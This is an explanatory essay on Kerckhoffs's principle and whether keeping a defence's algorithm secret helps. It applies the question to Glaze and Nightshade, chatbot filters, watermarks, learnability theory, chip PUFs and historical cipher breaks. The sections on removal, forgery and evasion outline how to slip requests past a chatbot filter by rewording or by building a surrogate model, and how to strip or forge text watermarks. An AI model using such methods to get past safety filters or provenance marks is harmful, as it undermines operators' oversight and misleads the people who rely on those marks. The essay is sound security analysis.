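# Does keeping a defence's algorithm secret protect it?

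## The principle, and what an attacker can observe

Some security tools use a secret algorithm but expose its output. For example, a program alters an artist's pictures so that AI models learn the wrong thing from them, and the artist then posts the altered pictures. An AI company hides a statistical mark, called a watermark, in its chatbot's text, and users copy that text wherever they like. A filter in front of a chatbot blocks some requests, and whoever sends a request learns whether it was blocked. Even if the developers keep the code secret, attackers can collect and study these outputs. Cryptographers have long asked whether a secret algorithm adds any protection in that situation, and the question now has practical importance for people who post pictures online.

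Glaze, for example, is a program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in March 2023 for artists who do not want image generators to copy their style. The team writes on the Glaze website that the program is free but not open source, to make attacks harder, and that it runs on the artist's own computer without a network connection. The licence for Nightshade, the group's second program, forbids users to modify the source code, according to VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available*. Neither the licence nor the closed code stops anyone from running a picture through the program and comparing the result with the original. Artists have to be able to do this, if only to check that their work still looks right.

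Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A key is a short, easily replaced secret value that selects one behaviour of a known algorithm. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883) lists six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

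He argued that if a system's design had to stay secret, only commanders-in-chief could really use it. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the system's material parts, such as its tables, codebooks and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. An army that wants all its officers to write in cipher must give them those parts, and any engagement in which one of them fights may then expose the system.

The mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into a theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, one for each key. A sender who holds key i turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver applies the inverse of Tᵢ to get M back. Shannon assumed "that the enemy knows the system being used", which means the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not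 the value of i.

He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He answered that if the enemy cannot tell which of several types of cipher the sender used, the choice of type can count as the first part of the key. He also called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

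A secret algorithm is a sort of key, but usually a poor one, because designers do not draw their algorithms at random from an enormous set. They choose among the few approaches that work, and a competent attacker can list many of these. Shannon also treated the extreme case, a system with one transformation and no choice of key. His theory assumes the enemy knows that transformation, so the system has no secrecy because the enemy can apply the inverse.

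The rule entered computer security as "open design", one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), still reproduce the passage in full. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than attackers' ignorance. If the key is separate from the mechanism, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering anyone, and sceptical users can check it before trusting it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it "simply not realistic" to keep a widely distributed system secret. As an example of wide distribution, Shan, Ding and colleagues report in *Nightshade* (2023) that their program was downloaded 250,000 times in five days.

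These authors reject a defence that fails once the secrecy ends, but none of them forbids secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that some people, especially in military security, accept that a defence should not depend on secrecy but would still keep the design secret to make the attacker's work harder.

### Why a key is a better secret than an algorithm

The substitution cipher, one of Shannon's examples, shows how an algorithm differs from a key, although the cipher is weak for other reasons. The algorithm is "replace each letter of the alphabet by another letter", and the key is the particular table of replacements. There are 26! such tables, about 4 × 10²⁶, and each fits on one line of paper. Two officers can agree on a table in a minute, and another pair can use a different one. A spy who steals a table can read the messages of the people who use it until they change it.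 If the secret were the algorithm itself, one theft would expose every user, and someone would have to invent a new cipher and get it to all of them.

In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe argue that people who cite Kerckhoffs's second requirement often forget this replacement clause in the third. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential but deceptive, and said an army should not count on it through a long campaign. He also pointed out that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every other message encrypted with the same key.

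Replacing a key or an algorithm also does not protect what an attacker has already copied, such as a recorded message or a picture saved before the latest version of Glaze came out. The Glaze team concedes that a future algorithm may overcome today's techniques and leave previously protected art vulnerable. This may be tolerable for a military order that matters for a few hours, but an artist's portfolio stays online for years.

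### How Glaze and Nightshade change a picture

Both programs add a protective perturbation, a small change to an image, meant to be hard for people to see, that disrupts AI models trained on it or applied to it. In symbols,

x' = x + δ, with |δ| < p.

Here x is the original picture as a grid of pixel values, δ is the change to those values, and x' is the picture the artist posts. The limit p keeps the change small. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of δ with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to a person, and sets p to 0.05. For Nightshade the limit is 0.07.

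Within the limit, the program searches for the δ that most misleads a model. Before an image generator of this kind learns from a picture, a feature extractor, written Φ, turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content and style. The generator then learns to connect those features with the words of the caption. The protection is possible because two pictures can look alike to a person and have quite different features.

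Glaze protects against style mimicry, in which a mimic trains a ready-made generator a little further on one artist's pictures, with the artist's name in the captions. Twenty pictures can be enough, and the training takes less than twenty minutes on a cheap graphics card. To prevent this, Glaze picks a target style T that is unlike the artist's own and makes a copy of the picture in that style. It then searches for the δ that brings the features of x + δ as close as possible to the features of the copy. Since the copy shows the same subject as the original, the small change that δ is allowed to make goes toward style. A model trained on such pictures learns to connect the artist's name with T. In the team's example, a picture that looks to people like a realistic charcoal portrait has features, for the model, something like those of a Jackson Pollock. When Shan and colleagues showed artists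 the results of mimicry on contemporary painters, 94.3% judged the protection successful, against 4.6% for pictures without Glaze. In that test the mimic did not try to remove the perturbation.

Nightshade is a poisoning attack on companies that train generators on scraped images. It corrupts how a model draws a subject, whereas Glaze disguises an artist's style. For example, a picture and its caption both show a dog, but δ moves the picture's features towards those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures will draw cats when users ask for dogs. The Nightshade user guide shows a "car" with four legs, a tail and the body of a cow. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed bad samples amounting to nearly a fifth of the training set, which is impractical when the set has billions of images. Shan, Ding and colleagues noticed that only some thousands of those images belong to any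 one subject, and found that about a hundred poisoned ones could be enough. Nightshade does little to protect an individual's style, and on the Nightshade (2024) download page the developers advise artists at risk of mimicry not to post pictures treated only with Nightshade.

Neither program has a key in the cryptographer's sense, meaning something the legitimate reader knows and the enemy does not. With Glaze, the admirer and the mimic download the same file, which has to mislead the mimic's model without disturbing the admirer. The nearest thing to a key is the target style T, which Glaze picks at random. In the published experiments it started from 1,119 candidates and kept the roughly 280 between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance from the artist's own style. That is few enough to try one by one, and a mimic who only wants the original style back may not need to know T. The change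 is different for every artwork, as the team stresses, but much of the difference comes from applying one procedure to different pictures, not from a secret that differs from user to user.

The procedure is not very secret either. Both papers print the core of it, and a research version of the Nightshade code is public, though it measures the size of δ differently from the app. The code of the apps themselves remains closed. The tests in both papers also assume informed opponents. In the Glaze paper, mimics know of the tool and respond with adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence using whatever the attacker knows about it. In the Nightshade paper, the model trainers know how the program generates its poison.

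### What an attacker may have

Closed code rules out only one of several things that an attacker might hold.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker gets it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Protected outputs only: altered images, watermarked text | By collecting what users post | Looking for what the outputs have in common; general-purpose image processing or rewording |
| Before-and-after pairs: an original item together with the version the defence made of it | By running the tool on one's own pictures | Training a model to turn the protected version back into the original |
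| Verdicts on chosen inputs | By querying a filter or a watermark detector | Changing an input until the verdict changes; training a copy of the hidden model |
| The code | From a leak, a publication, or by taking a downloaded program apart | Adaptive attacks; unlimited tests in private |
| The key, where there is one | By theft or carelessness | Whatever the legitimate holder can do, until the holder replaces it |

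Cryptographers assume that the attacker has everything in the table except the key. A developer who relies on closed code hopes that the attacker lacks the fourth item, but the attacker may still have the first three.

With a public tool, the step from the first row to the second is easy. Shan, Cryan and colleagues timed Glaze at 1.2 minutes per picture on one graphics card, so a thousand before-and-after pairs would take twenty hours. The team in Chicago would not notice, because the program works offline and sends no pictures back to them. They designed it that way for the artists' sake, but as a result they cannot count or limit the pictures a user puts through it. They have more control over WebGlaze, the browser version, which runs on servers they pay for and is open by invitation only. A watermark on generated text is harder to study in this way, because the chatbot never wrote an unmarked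 version of the same passage for an attacker to compare with the marked one.

The third row describes black-box access, the ability to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its workings. The operator of a widely used filter has to give users this access, but can watch for suspicious series of queries and stop them.

### Removing, forging and evading

What an attacker needs from the table depends on the goal, and there are broadly three.

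Removal means taking the protection off an item that has it. For images this is usually called purification, which means processing a protected image so that its protective perturbation no longer works. The mimic has x' and wants a picture that will teach a model the artist's real style. The picture need not match x exactly, as long as its features are close to those of x and it is good enough to train on. With before-and-after pairs, the mimic can train a neural network to produce such pictures by giving it x', comparing its output with x, and adjusting it to reduce the difference. Glaze took 500 steps of optimisation to find each δ in the published experiments, but the network repeats none of them. It only has to estimate δ fairly well and subtract it. LightShed, a method for stripping Nightshade's changes from pictures, uses publicly available examples to identify what those changes look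 like.

In forgery, the attacker instead puts a defence's mark on something the defence never handled. For instance, a forger might put a company's watermark on a defamatory text written by a person, so that the company's model gets the blame. A watermark detector examines only the text and has no record of where it came from, so the forger can use any method that produces text the detector accepts. Forging Glaze would be pointless, since anyone can run the real program and a picture gets no special treatment for having been through it.

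Someone who wants to evade a defence leaves it in place and gets an item past it, such as a harmful request that the filter takes for a harmless one. Black-box access can be enough for this. The attacker rewords the request and tries again, or else trains a surrogate model, a copy of the hidden model, on the hidden model's answers, and looks for weaknesses in the copy. The surrogate may differ from the original in size and internal structure. It has to agree with the original only on the kind of input that the attacker means to send. (With watermarks evasion and removal run together, since a person who strips the mark from a text also gets it past the detector.)

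So none of the three goals requires the attacker to recover the algorithm. Removal requires an approximate inverse that works on typical pictures, forgery requires some items that pass a check, and evasion can succeed with a single input that the filter misclassifies. The algorithm alone would not always be enough either. Glaze computes δ from the original picture, which the mimic does not have, so even a mimic with the source code would have to work back from x' to x. One obvious way to do that is to run the program on many other pictures and train a network on the pairs, which does not require the source code.

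## Why some outputs reveal the rule behind them and others do not

To clean a protected picture, a mimic has to estimate what the program did to it, and may have only other treated pictures as evidence. Even with the same kind of data, this can be trivial or impossible for any computer. The size of the secret matters less than one might expect. An invented defence much simpler than Glaze can illustrate this.

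### A fixed pattern

Suppose a program adds the same pattern, δ, to every black and white picture it processes. Each picture has a million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. Before releasing the program, the developer chose δ by tossing a coin for each pixel, with heads raising its brightness by 2 levels and tails lowering it by 2. People would hardly notice the change. There are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, compared with 2^128 possible keys for a typical modern cipher, so nobody will guess the right one.

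Nobody needs to, because one before-and-after pair gives the pattern exactly:

δ = x' − x.

An attacker who can run the program can feed it a plain grey picture and subtract the grey from the result. The attacker can then clean every picture the program has treated or will treat.

Without any originals, the attacker needs more pictures but hardly more skill. At any one pixel, the brightness of ordinary pictures varies around some mean μ with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. The attacker collects n protected pictures and averages them. Since δ is the same in all of them, it survives the averaging, while the differences between the pictures largely cancel out. The result is

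μ + δ, give or take about σ/√n.

The attacker then estimates μ by averaging ordinary pictures, which are plentiful on the web, and subtracts it from the average of the protected pictures. With σ = 50 grey levels, averaging a hundred protected pictures leaves noise of about 5 levels, which hides a pattern of 2 levels. With 10,000 pictures, the noise falls to about 0.5 levels and the pattern becomes visible. The attacker then mistakes a raised pixel for a lowered one, or the reverse, only when the noise exceeds four times its typical size, which happens at about thirty pixels in a million.

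The calculation assumes that the attacker knows μ precisely. If the attacker estimated μ by averaging only 10,000 ordinary pictures, the noise would rise to 0.7 and the number of mistaken pixels to about 2,300. The calculation also assumes that the protected pictures resemble ordinary ones apart from δ. If they all came from a painter who likes dark skies, the estimate would contain a trace of her skies, although an attacker could probably separate those smooth areas from a pattern that varies randomly from pixel to pixel. Averaging like this also works on some real watermarks.

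The million coin tosses worked as a secret until the program put all of them in the same places in every picture it released.

### When the change depends on the picture

The developer might respond by making the change depend on the picture. The new version raises a pixel by 2 levels if it is brighter than its left-hand neighbour and lowers it by 2 otherwise, leaving the first pixel of each row unchanged. Averaging now fails because the change at any given place is upward about as often as downward. A before-and-after pair still gives δ for its own picture, but subtracting that δ from another picture would be wrong at about half the pixels.

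The program applies the same rule to every picture. An attacker who does not know the rule can train a network on pairs of original and protected pictures, and may need very few, because each pixel is an example of the rule and a single picture has a million of them. The rule is also easy to reverse. A pixel that was brighter than its neighbour goes up by 2, and the neighbour goes up by at most 2, so the brighter pixel stays brighter. The attacker can therefore compare the two in the protected picture and work out which way the program moved each pixel.

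A trained network does not have to discover the rule in this explicit form. If its training rewards a small squared difference between its output g(x') and the original x, then with enough data and capacity it approaches the average of all the originals that could have produced x':

g(x') = E[x | x'] = x' − E[δ | x'].

The last term is the average change, given the protected picture. The attack works well if x' nearly determines δ and the same relation between them holds in pictures outside the training set. For Glaze, this relation is much more complicated than a comparison of neighbours, but it probably has some regularity because the search procedure is always the same. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network can learn it from a practical number of pairs.

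### Functions that nobody can feasibly learn

The developer would be safe from this attack if δ depended on the picture in a way that no learner could work out. Cryptographers have good reason to think such functions exist. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) opens with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had put a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried.

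Replies that merely look random would not win Turing's bet. Many programs have produced random-looking numbers with the rule xⱼ₊₁ = a·xⱼ + b, keeping only the remainder after division by some n. If n is 101 and the outputs are 10, 73 and 9, the differences between them are 63 and −64. The second difference must equal a times the first, give or take a multiple of 101. The only a below 101 that fits is 7, so b is 3 and the next number will be 66. Goldreich and colleagues note that an observer can predict the numbers even without knowing a, b or n.

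Their own definition is much stricter. Consider a collection of functions, each of which turns a string of k bits into another string of k bits. A key of k bits picks one function from the collection, and anyone who has the key can compute that function quickly. A tester without the key gets a sealed box. It contains either a function from the collection, picked by a random key, or a truly random function, which answers each new input with k fresh coin tosses. She may submit whatever inputs she likes, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 or 0. The collection is pseudorandom if, for every feasible tester T and every polynomial Q,

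|Pr[T outputs 1, keyed function] − Pr[T outputs 1, random function]| < 1/Q(k)

once k is large enough. "Feasible" means that T's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k.

The definition also rules out prediction. Goldreich and colleagues describe an exam in which a learner queries the box for as long as her computing time allows, then names an input x that she has not tried. She receives the true answer f(x) and a random string, in random order, and has to say which is which. If the box holds a truly random function, her earlier queries don't help, and she is right exactly half the time. If she did noticeably better with a keyed function, her success rate would distinguish the two kinds of box, which contradicts the definition. So she cannot predict f(x), or even recognise it noticeably better than by guessing.

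The paper also shows how to build such functions from a generator G, which stretches a random string of k bits into 2k bits that no feasible test can distinguish from random ones. To compute f, one starts with the key as the current string. For each bit of the input, one applies G to the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. For the input 101, one keeps the right half, then the left, then the right. An input of 128 bits takes 128 applications of G, although a full table of the function would have 2^128 entries.

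The proof replaces the strings that G produces with truly random ones, one level at a time. If a tester could distinguish the finished function from a random one, she would have to gain part of her advantage at one of these k replacements, which would mean she could distinguish G's output from random bits. The result depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

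The attacker here usually has enough information to identify the key, but not enough computing time to find it. Rivest, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991), recalls Shannon's estimate of how much intercepted text makes the key unique. It is the length of the key in bits divided by the redundancy of the language, which Rivest puts at about 2.3 bits per letter for English. For a 128-bit key, that is about 56 letters. With more text than that, only one key is expected to turn the cryptogram into acceptable English, but the attacker still has to find it among 2^128 possible keys.

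Rivest calls machine learning and codebreaking "sister fields". A codebreaker knows the general system and looks for the key, much as a learner knows a class of functions and looks for the one that produced the data. Intercepted messages paired with their encrypted versions correspond to training examples, and choosing messages to be encrypted corresponds to making queries.

A rule with a short description can be hard to learn, even for someone who can experiment freely. Goldreich and colleagues remark that physicists hope the laws of nature are simple, can do experiments, and are content with an approximate answer. Physicists seem to rely on these advantages, but if one-way functions exist, the same advantages are not enough to learn a pseudorandom function, even though it is easy to compute from a short key.

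In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant found unlearnable functions in simpler classes, including threshold circuits of fixed depth, which are close relatives of small neural networks. An efficient method for learning these circuits from examples could be used to break RSA, a widely used cipher. Some earlier results applied only to learners that had to write their answer in a prescribed form. Kearns and Valiant's result covers any learner that predicts well, so an attacker can't get around it by switching to a different type of model.

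The theorem shows that no single efficient method can learn every threshold circuit under every distribution of inputs, but this doesn't make a typical threshold circuit hard to learn. The hard cases are circuits built in the proof to carry out the operations of a cipher. According to Rivest, their inputs even include intermediate results already worked out, so that a simple circuit can finish the computation. An image protection is unlikely to be one of these cases by accident, since its developers optimised it for something else.

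Even within one class of rules, whether an attacker can work out the rule can depend on her access. A finite automaton reads a text symbol by symbol and moves between a fixed number of states, as some simple word filters do. Kearns and Valiant showed that automata are hard to learn from examples alone. But Rivest reports a result by Dana Angluin that a learner can identify any automaton exactly, with a manageable number of questions, if she can choose inputs and also propose guesses, receiving a counterexample if a guess is wrong. For Boolean formulae, Angluin and Michael Kharitonov found that choosing inputs does not help.

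### What hiding the code adds

In theory, keeping a function's code secret gives very little protection if an attacker can learn the function from queries. This point comes up in work on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still does its job but nobody can understand how. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman once considered making public-key encryption by publishing a scrambled version of a secret encryption program. The full version of a later obfuscation paper by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) quotes their condition that the program must be "complicated enough to prevent its identification from input-output pairs".

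The original paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), asks whether scrambling could make code no more useful than black-box access. The answer is that no method can do this for all programs. The proof uses two programs that share two secret strings, α and β, of k bits each:

- C answers β if its input is α, and a row of zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the answer is β.

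Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C's code and get a 1. With only black-box access, she has no code to give D. She would have to guess α, with a one in 2^k chance on each try, and until she did, she could not tell C from a program that always outputs zeros.

The example works only because nobody can learn C by querying it. If a function is exactly learnable from queries, Barak and colleagues observe, the difference between having the code and having black-box access "disappears", because anyone with access can write a program that does the same thing. The fixed pattern is such a case. One grey picture gives the attacker a complete substitute for the developer's program, so the original code would add nothing. Wee proves in *On obfuscating point functions* that, under one strict definition, the functions that can be obfuscated are exactly those that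 are efficiently learnable from queries, so obfuscation in that sense is possible only when an attacker could already reproduce the function without seeing the code.

The theory is more pessimistic about hidden code than practice warrants, for two reasons. It treats any polynomial number of queries as feasible, but a real attacker may find a million queries harder than taking the program apart. It also concerns exact copies, whereas a trained network is usually an approximate copy that may fail on unusual inputs. In such cases, hiding the code still makes the attacker's work harder. With a program like Glaze, though, queries are free and nobody counts them, so closed code adds protection only for whatever a network cannot learn from them. The developer would like to protect that remainder by making the code in the downloaded app unreadable, but the impossibility result means that no general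 method can guarantee this in the black-box sense.

### A different secret in every chip

So far, all users have shared the same hidden function. Giving each user a different one would limit the damage, as separate keys do for a cipher, but it would not protect the copy under attack. One type of computer chip provides good measurements of how quickly an attacker can break that copy.

An arbiter physical unclonable function is a circuit used to tell one chip from another. Two electrical signals start together and race through k stages. The input, called a challenge, has one bit for each stage, which decides whether the signals go straight on or swap paths. At the end, a component called the arbiter outputs a 0 or a 1, depending on which signal arrived first. Some paths are faster than others because of tiny manufacturing irregularities, which differ from chip to chip and which even the manufacturer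 can't reproduce. A bank could record a chip's responses to some challenges and then build the chip into a card. It could later check the card by repeating a few of those challenges, so the card wouldn't need a stored key that a thief could read out.

The weakness is that the delays simply add up. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, use the standard linear model of the circuit. If bᵢ is the i-th bit of the challenge, with 1 standing for a swap, then the final time difference is

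Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖΦₖ + wₖ₊₁, where Φₗ = (1 − 2bₗ)(1 − 2bₗ₊₁)…(1 − 2bₖ),

and the response is the sign of Δ. The w's combine the delays of the particular chip and never change. Each Φ is +1 or −1, because every later swap turns a lead into a lag. An attacker who sees the challenge can work out all the Φ's, so for a chip with 64 stages only 65 numbers remain unknown. Each response shows on which side of a flat boundary a known point lies. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such boundaries, needed these amounts of data:

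| Stages | Correct predictions | Responses observed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95% | 640 | 0.01 seconds |
| 64 | 99% | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 64 | 99.9% | 18,050 | 0.60 seconds |
| 128 | 95% | 1,350 | 0.06 seconds |
| 128 | 99% | 5,570 | 0.51 seconds |
| 128 | 99.9% | 39,200 | 2.10 seconds |

A 64-stage chip has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible challenges, so these attackers saw only a tiny fraction of them. Doubling the number of stages roughly doubles the data needed, which would not stop an attacker. A 64-stage chip also repeats its own earlier responses only about 95% of the time when the temperature changes by 45 degrees, so a bank that allows for such changes would also have to accept a model that is 95% accurate.

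Rührmair and colleagues took their responses from a noise-free simulation, so their results might not hold for real chips, which are noisier. In a follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013) repeated the attack on twenty real circuits of two kinds, with 200,000 responses from each. The attack's performance was very close to that on simulated data. They kept the chips at room temperature and measured each response five times, which someone with a stolen card could also do.

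More complicated circuits are harder to model. One design sends the same challenge through several arbiter circuits and combines their outputs by XOR, which gives 1 when the number of 1s is odd. With 64 stages, a 99% accurate model of four combined circuits took 12,000 responses and under four minutes of training, while six circuits took 200,000 responses and 31 hours. The 2010 paper reports no successful attack on six circuits of 128 stages. But designers cannot keep adding circuits, because each one makes the combined response less reliable. Rührmair and colleagues also point out that eight combined circuits of 256 stages contain as much randomness as one circuit of 2,048 stages but are far harder to model, so the amount of secret material is a poor guide to security, as it was with the million coin tosses.

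The chip can stop the attack, at least by someone who can't probe its inside, by passing its responses through a one-way hash before releasing anything. The hash is a function that scrambles the responses so that they can't be recovered. The chip must correct any errors in them first, because one wrong bit would change the whole result. An image protection can't use this remedy, because its output still has to be a picture that people want to look at.

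### How close a guess has to be

A similar difficulty arises if a developer generates δ with a pseudorandom function that uses a key and the picture to decide which pixel values go up and which go down. Before-and-after pairs would then not help anyone predict the pattern for a new picture. But the pattern would be equivalent to random noise, and small random noise mostly leaves a picture's features where they were, which is why Glaze has to search for its δ. The changes have to be small because people who look at a protected picture have no key to unscramble it, whereas the recipient of an encrypted message has one.

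Ciphers also have the advantage that a nearly correct key is normally useless. Rivest explains that codebreakers usually aim for the exact key because the functions used in cryptography do not allow good approximations. If they did, an attacker could start from a random 128-bit key, change one bit at a time, keep each change that improved the decrypted text, and reach the right key in about 128 steps. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one bit produces gibberish, so the attacker cannot tell that it is close.

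The substitution cipher fails this test. A codebreaker who has 20 of the 26 letters right can read most of a message, and can identify the vowels first and then work on the rest. Rivest describes another exception, in which the sender combines each bit of the message with the output of a secret function f, applied to the last few bits of the cryptogram. The attacker can see those bits, so an error in decrypting one bit does not affect the next. An attacker whose copy of f is right 99% of the time can therefore read 99% of the message.

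Image protections are like these exceptions. The attacker who averaged 10,000 pictures got about thirty pixels of the fixed pattern wrong. Subtracting that estimate from a protected picture leaves about thirty pixels in a million off by 4 grey levels and restores the rest exactly, which should be more than enough for a mimic who wants training material. A codebreaker whose 128-bit key had thirty wrong bits could not read any of the message.

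## What happened to ciphers whose design was secret

Armies and companies have often kept a cipher's design secret as well as its key. Outsiders can learn the design by working it out from the cipher's outputs, by taking apart a device or program that contains it, or through a leak. British codebreakers reconstructed the German army's Lorenz machine from its messages alone. Researchers later uncovered the ciphers in the MIFARE Classic smart card and in TETRA, a radio standard for police forces, mainly by examining devices that used them.

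All three systems use stream ciphers. A stream cipher turns a key into a long series of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the message by XOR. If C is the message and K the keystream, the cryptogram is

Z = C + K,

where + stands for XOR, so 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver adds K again, which cancels it and leaves C. This is safe only if nobody can predict K and the sender never uses the same stretch of it twice.

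### Lorenz: a machine reconstructed from its messages

From 1941 the German army encrypted high-level teleprinter messages with the Lorenz SZ40 cipher machine, and later with its successor, the SZ42. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who called the machine Tunny, had never seen one. But they noticed that each message began with twelve letters, the indicator, and guessed that these gave the starting positions of twelve wheels.

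On 30 August 1941 an operator in Vienna sent Athens two long messages with the same indicator, HQIBPEXEZMUG. One had 3,976 symbols and the other about 500 more, according to Tiltman, in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*. With the same settings, the machine had produced the same keystream, which cancels when the two cryptograms are added:

Z₁ + Z₂ = (C₁ + K) + (C₂ + K) = C₁ + C₂.

John Tiltman could now guess a word in one message, add it to this sum, and check whether the result was readable German in the other. Tutte explains in *FISH and I* that the operator had made this easier by typing the same report twice, with more spaces and punctuation in one version. Text that Tiltman had recovered from one version would appear a few places further on in the other. If the operator had typed exactly the same text, the sum would have been all zeros and useless. In about ten days Tiltman read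 the shorter message to its end. He then added the decrypted text to its own cryptogram and got 3,976 consecutive symbols of keystream, in effect a long before-and-after pair, without access to the machine.

For about four months nobody could explain the keystream. Then William Tutte, a young mathematician, wrote out the first of each symbol's five bits in rows and looked for patterns that repeated vertically. The indicators had used 25 different letters in eleven of their positions but only 23 in the last, so he made the rows 23 × 25 = 575 bits long to test both numbers at once. He found few vertical repeats but many along a diagonal, which meant the rows were one bit too long. Rows of 574 bits worked well, and rows of 41, a factor of 574, worked even better.

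A wheel with 41 positions had therefore contributed to the keystream. After removing its contribution, Tutte found that the remaining bits came from a second wheel, with 43 positions, that sometimes stood still. His colleagues then analysed the other four series of bits and found that five pairs of wheels produced the keystream, and two more wheels controlled when the second wheel of each pair moved. These five second wheels always moved together. The codebreakers had worked this out by January 1942, more than three years before an Allied team found two of the machines in Field Marshal Kesselring's communications train.

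The British worked out the design entirely from its outputs, but Tutte thought they had needed two German mistakes to do it. These were the repeated indicator and too many long runs of the same symbol on the irregular wheels. He believed the Germans would have got away with either mistake alone. They soon corrected the wheels, and Tutte's first method failed on another thousand letters of keystream that the British obtained in 1942.

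By then, however, the British knew the design and needed only the key, meaning the current wheel patterns and starting positions. Once they had the patterns, Tutte could find the starting positions from a single message. He took the first two of each symbol's five bits, noted whether each bit changed from one symbol to the next, and added the two results. Because the irregular wheels often stood still together, their contribution to this sum was 0 about 70% of the time. That of German military text was 0 about 60% of the time. With the regular wheels in the right starting positions, their own contribution would then match the cryptogram's in about

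0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of places, compared with about 50% for wrong positions. There were 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs of positions to try for the first two regular wheels. Post Office engineers mechanised the counting, and this work led to Colossus, one of the first electronic computers.

### MIFARE Classic: through the chip and through the radio link

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card made by NXP. London's Oyster card, the Dutch public transport card and many office entrances used it, and about 200 million were in use in 2008. NXP kept the card's cipher, Crypto-1, secret. According to Nohl, Evans and colleagues in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, the cipher's 48-bit key was already too short to resist a determined attacker, and the cards' security depended largely on the belief that nobody outside knew the cipher.

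Nohl and colleagues got the design from the chip. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, polished the chip down layer by layer, and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip had several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types, so once the team had identified one gate of a type, software could find the others. They then traced the connections by hand in the corner of the chip that held the cipher. The photographs did not show in what order the key and the card's identity number entered the cipher. The team inferred this order from the system's behaviour, by altering both and observing which combinations a card and reader still accepted.

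A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked from the communication between card and reader. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) describes a device costing about €40 that could pose as a card with any identity number. The group also had a reader whose key they could set. By choosing the numbers that their false card sent, they could set the cipher's 48-bit internal state to any value and then record the first encrypted bit from the reader. If flipping one bit of the state changed the encrypted bit, the cipher must have used that bit to compute it, and they found twenty such bits.

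The Radboud group guessed that Crypto-1 had the same structure as Hitag2, a similar NXP cipher whose design was already on the internet. In Hitag2, five small circuits with four inputs each feed a sixth circuit with five inputs. The tables for these circuits have 5 × 16 + 32 = 112 entries in all, which the group could fill in by experiment, whereas a table for an arbitrary function of twenty bits would have about a million. The group also drew on a talk in which Nohl and Henryk Plötz had revealed part of Crypto-1's design. The cipher's outputs supplied most of what these sources left out.

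One attack did not need the design at all. The card's random numbers came from a 16-bit generator that restarted in the same state whenever the card powered up. An attacker who timed a request correctly could make the card repeat a number, and with it a stretch of keystream. In March 2008 de Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia (2008), in *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic*, used this weakness to recover secret data from a card's memory. Knowledge of the design then made it possible to recover the keys themselves:

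| Attack on Crypto-1 | What the attacker needs | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | Two recorded exchanges and 64 programmable chips | Under 50 minutes |
| Tables computed in advance (Nohl and colleagues) | Two exchanges with a reader and a few terabytes of tables | Minutes |
| A smaller table (Garcia and colleagues) | 4,096 exchanges with a reader and one terabyte | 2 to 14 minutes to collect the exchanges, then a quick search |
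| Solving for half of the internal state at a time (Garcia and colleagues) | One or two exchanges with a reader and 8 megabytes | Under a second |

The fastest attack works because the twenty bits the cipher uses are all in odd-numbered places. An attacker can reconstruct the bits in odd and even places separately, with about half a million candidates for each set, and then look for a pair that fits. Trying every state of the cipher would take 2⁴⁸ tests, or about 280 trillion.

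Crypto-1 had stayed out of public view for fourteen years when Nohl and his collaborators announced their first results on 28 December 2007, according to the University of Virginia Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) reports that the Radboud group demonstrated a practical attack ten weeks later, on 7 March, using the entrance to its own university building. NXP asked a court to stop publication, but the judge refused on 18 July. According to the slides for Garcia's talk *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (2008), the judge reasoned that any damage would come from the cards' apparent deficiencies and not from the publication.

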